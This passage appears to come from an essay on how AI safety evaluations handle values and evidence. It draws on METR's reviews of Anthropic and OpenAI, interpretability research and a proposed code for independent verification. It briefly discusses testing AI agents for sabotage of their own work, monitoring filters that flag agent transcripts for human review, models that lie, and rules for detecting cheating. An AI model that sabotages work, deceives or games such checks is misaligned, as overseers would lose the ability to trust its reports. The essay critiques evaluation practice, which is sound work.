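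Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's other claims. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that had too few respondents and a problematic framing. METR's criticism did not show that the conclusion was false.

In the autumn Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.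 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would also help competitors go faster. He may be right, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgment much as it used to rely on Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from the answer, but it is not the kind of open criticism Longino had in mind.

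### How well anyone needs to understand a model

Some alignment researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, trying to explain a network's behaviour by the computations that cause it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the value-free ideal seems unattainable in this field and is probably undesirable. Their main reasons are that the precision people need from an explanation depends on what they want to do with it, and so does the amount of evidence researchers demand. They therefore compare the field to climate science and public health instead of theoretical physics.

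The point about precision does not refute the ideal. Suppose an explanation predicts a network's internal activity to within 10%. That may be precise enough for an engineer who wants to nudge the model's behaviour, but not nearly enough for one who wants to guarantee that the model never does something. The two engineers are asking different questions. Once somebody has fixed the precision and the way to measure it, a sceptic can run the network and check whether the explanation meets the standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own test of faithfulness compares the activity an explanation predicts with the activity in the model. The field is better placed here than toxicology, because researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly and do not have to classify borderline liver samples.

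Their other reason, the argument from inductive risk, has more force. Before a researcher tells a company that she has found the part of the network that produces lies, she must decide how many cases to check. If the company will use her finding to monitor the model, a missed exception could be serious. But that shows only that complete value-freedom is unattainable in such cases, and Menon and Stegenga's version of the ideal does not require it.

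### When researchers want a result

Researchers who openly want to prevent a disaster may find signs of one too easily. Suppose a researcher who fears deceptive AI tries 500 prompts, gets one lie and publishes that conversation. She has shown that the model can lie, but a reader who does not know about the other 499 prompts will think that it lies often. A researcher whose employer sells the model is tempted instead to try 20 prompts, find nothing and stop. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

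It is better to make both kinds of result easy to check than to ban people with strong convictions from the field, since a ban would remove most of those who want to do the work. Navaie looked for signs of such openness to checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations.

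The sample is very small, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. The 95% confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, and it does not account for classification errors. The criterion also makes a low figure likely, because a paper cannot cite a replication published after it. Navaie calls the results indicative and plans a larger study with a second person classifying the papers.

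In a separate audit of eight well-known papers, Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in his own table three of the four groups score between 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Readers can check his claim and notice the discrepancy because he published the table.

He proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses and methods before they start, report failures as well as successes, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. For any major safety claim, they would arrange for at least one independent team to try to refute it. The requirements grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label conjecture as conjecture and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a system normally has to satisfy all eight principles. When publication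 would be dangerous, researchers could redact some details, show them only to vetted outsiders or delay their release, but they would have to record publicly that they had done so and why.

Under the code, how much checking a claim receives depends on the possible harm and is settled before anyone knows the result, which is a sensible place for a value judgment. However, Navaie also wants people to scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. If a field checks only its reassuring results, the alarming ones will pile up untested, and honest studies can add up to skewed evidence, as they did with the heart drugs. Navaie's strictest tier also covers claims used to justify government decisions, so it can apply to warnings as well as reassurances, and journals would have to apply it to both.

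### What four positions would tell a tester

If a company asks a tester to find out whether its AI agents sabotage their own work, strict value-freedom requires her to report what the agents did and let others decide whether to call them safe. That is good advice for the result of a single experiment, but it is less helpful when there are too many cases to report. According to Raj, Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Nobody can publish every doubtful case with a note on how to read it, so whoever sets the filter has to decide how many missed problems to accept for each hour of reviewers' time saved.

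On Douglas's account, the tester may set the filter to catch more cases because missing real sabotage would be worse than wasting that hour, but she may not change it because the company, or campaigners against it, would like a different total. Outsiders cannot see her reasons, however, just as they could not see those of the toxicologists who chose insensitive rats.

Longino's approach would have people with different assumptions criticise the filter. In AI, companies control who can take part, because critics cannot begin without access to the model. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's June report, and METR said that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports changing no conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation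 as formal oversight.

If values need democratic endorsement, the tester should ask who approved the balance between missed sabotage and wasted hours. At present, that is mostly the company. LaCroix wants the people a system affects to be able to contest how others set its goals and evaluate it. A parliament could decide how much worse a dangerous release is than a delay, and the tester could apply that decision. But the release might harm people in countries that had no vote. A vote also can't make a weak test informative, so the tester would still need the other three kinds of advice.

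### Rules for the people who run the tests

Testers should report their results under every reasonable scoring rule that would change the conclusion, as METR's table of time horizons does in three lines. They should also say which question each rule answers. Otherwise, a company can quote 11.3 hours and a campaigner 270 hours, both accurately, from the same report.

Testers should also fix the main scoring rule, the number of attempts and the result that would count as crossing a threshold before they see the data. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, so nobody can suspect it of inventing one to suit GPT-5.6 Sol. If the data show that a rule was foolish, testers can change it and publish both versions. A threshold must be worded precisely enough that two informed readers would agree on whether a model has crossed it. METR and Anthropic examined the same models and did not fully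 agree. Before relying on a test that finds no fault, testers should plant one and confirm that the test can detect it.

Every report that recommends an action should say who would be harmed by each possible error. OpenAI could have written that if its safeguards on ChatGPT agent were unnecessary, biology students would lose some useful answers, but if it left out safeguards that were needed, strangers might lose their lives. A sentence like this lets readers who weigh the two harms differently say so. It is more useful than a general statement of the researchers' values because it connects those values to a particular choice. The report should state the evidence for the danger separately, in the same words it would use if the precaution had fewer drawbacks.

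Outsiders should be able to check the result, and the company alone should not choose who does so. Navaie suggests using a lottery to pick which claims an independent team must try to reproduce, so that a laboratory cannot steer the team towards its best work. The checkers need the right to publish their conclusions without approval, even if the company may remove technical details. METR had something close to this right at Anthropic, where it could share its main conclusions freely and say what kinds of evidence the company had removed, but it did not have it at OpenAI in June.

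Outside checks take money and time, and Navaie expects a company that accepts them to fall behind if its competitors do not. He proposes that conferences require them for important safety claims, and that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute such claims. Conferences could immediately require rival scorings and a sentence on who bears each error, because authors need nobody's permission to write them. But outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, either voluntarily or because a government requires it.
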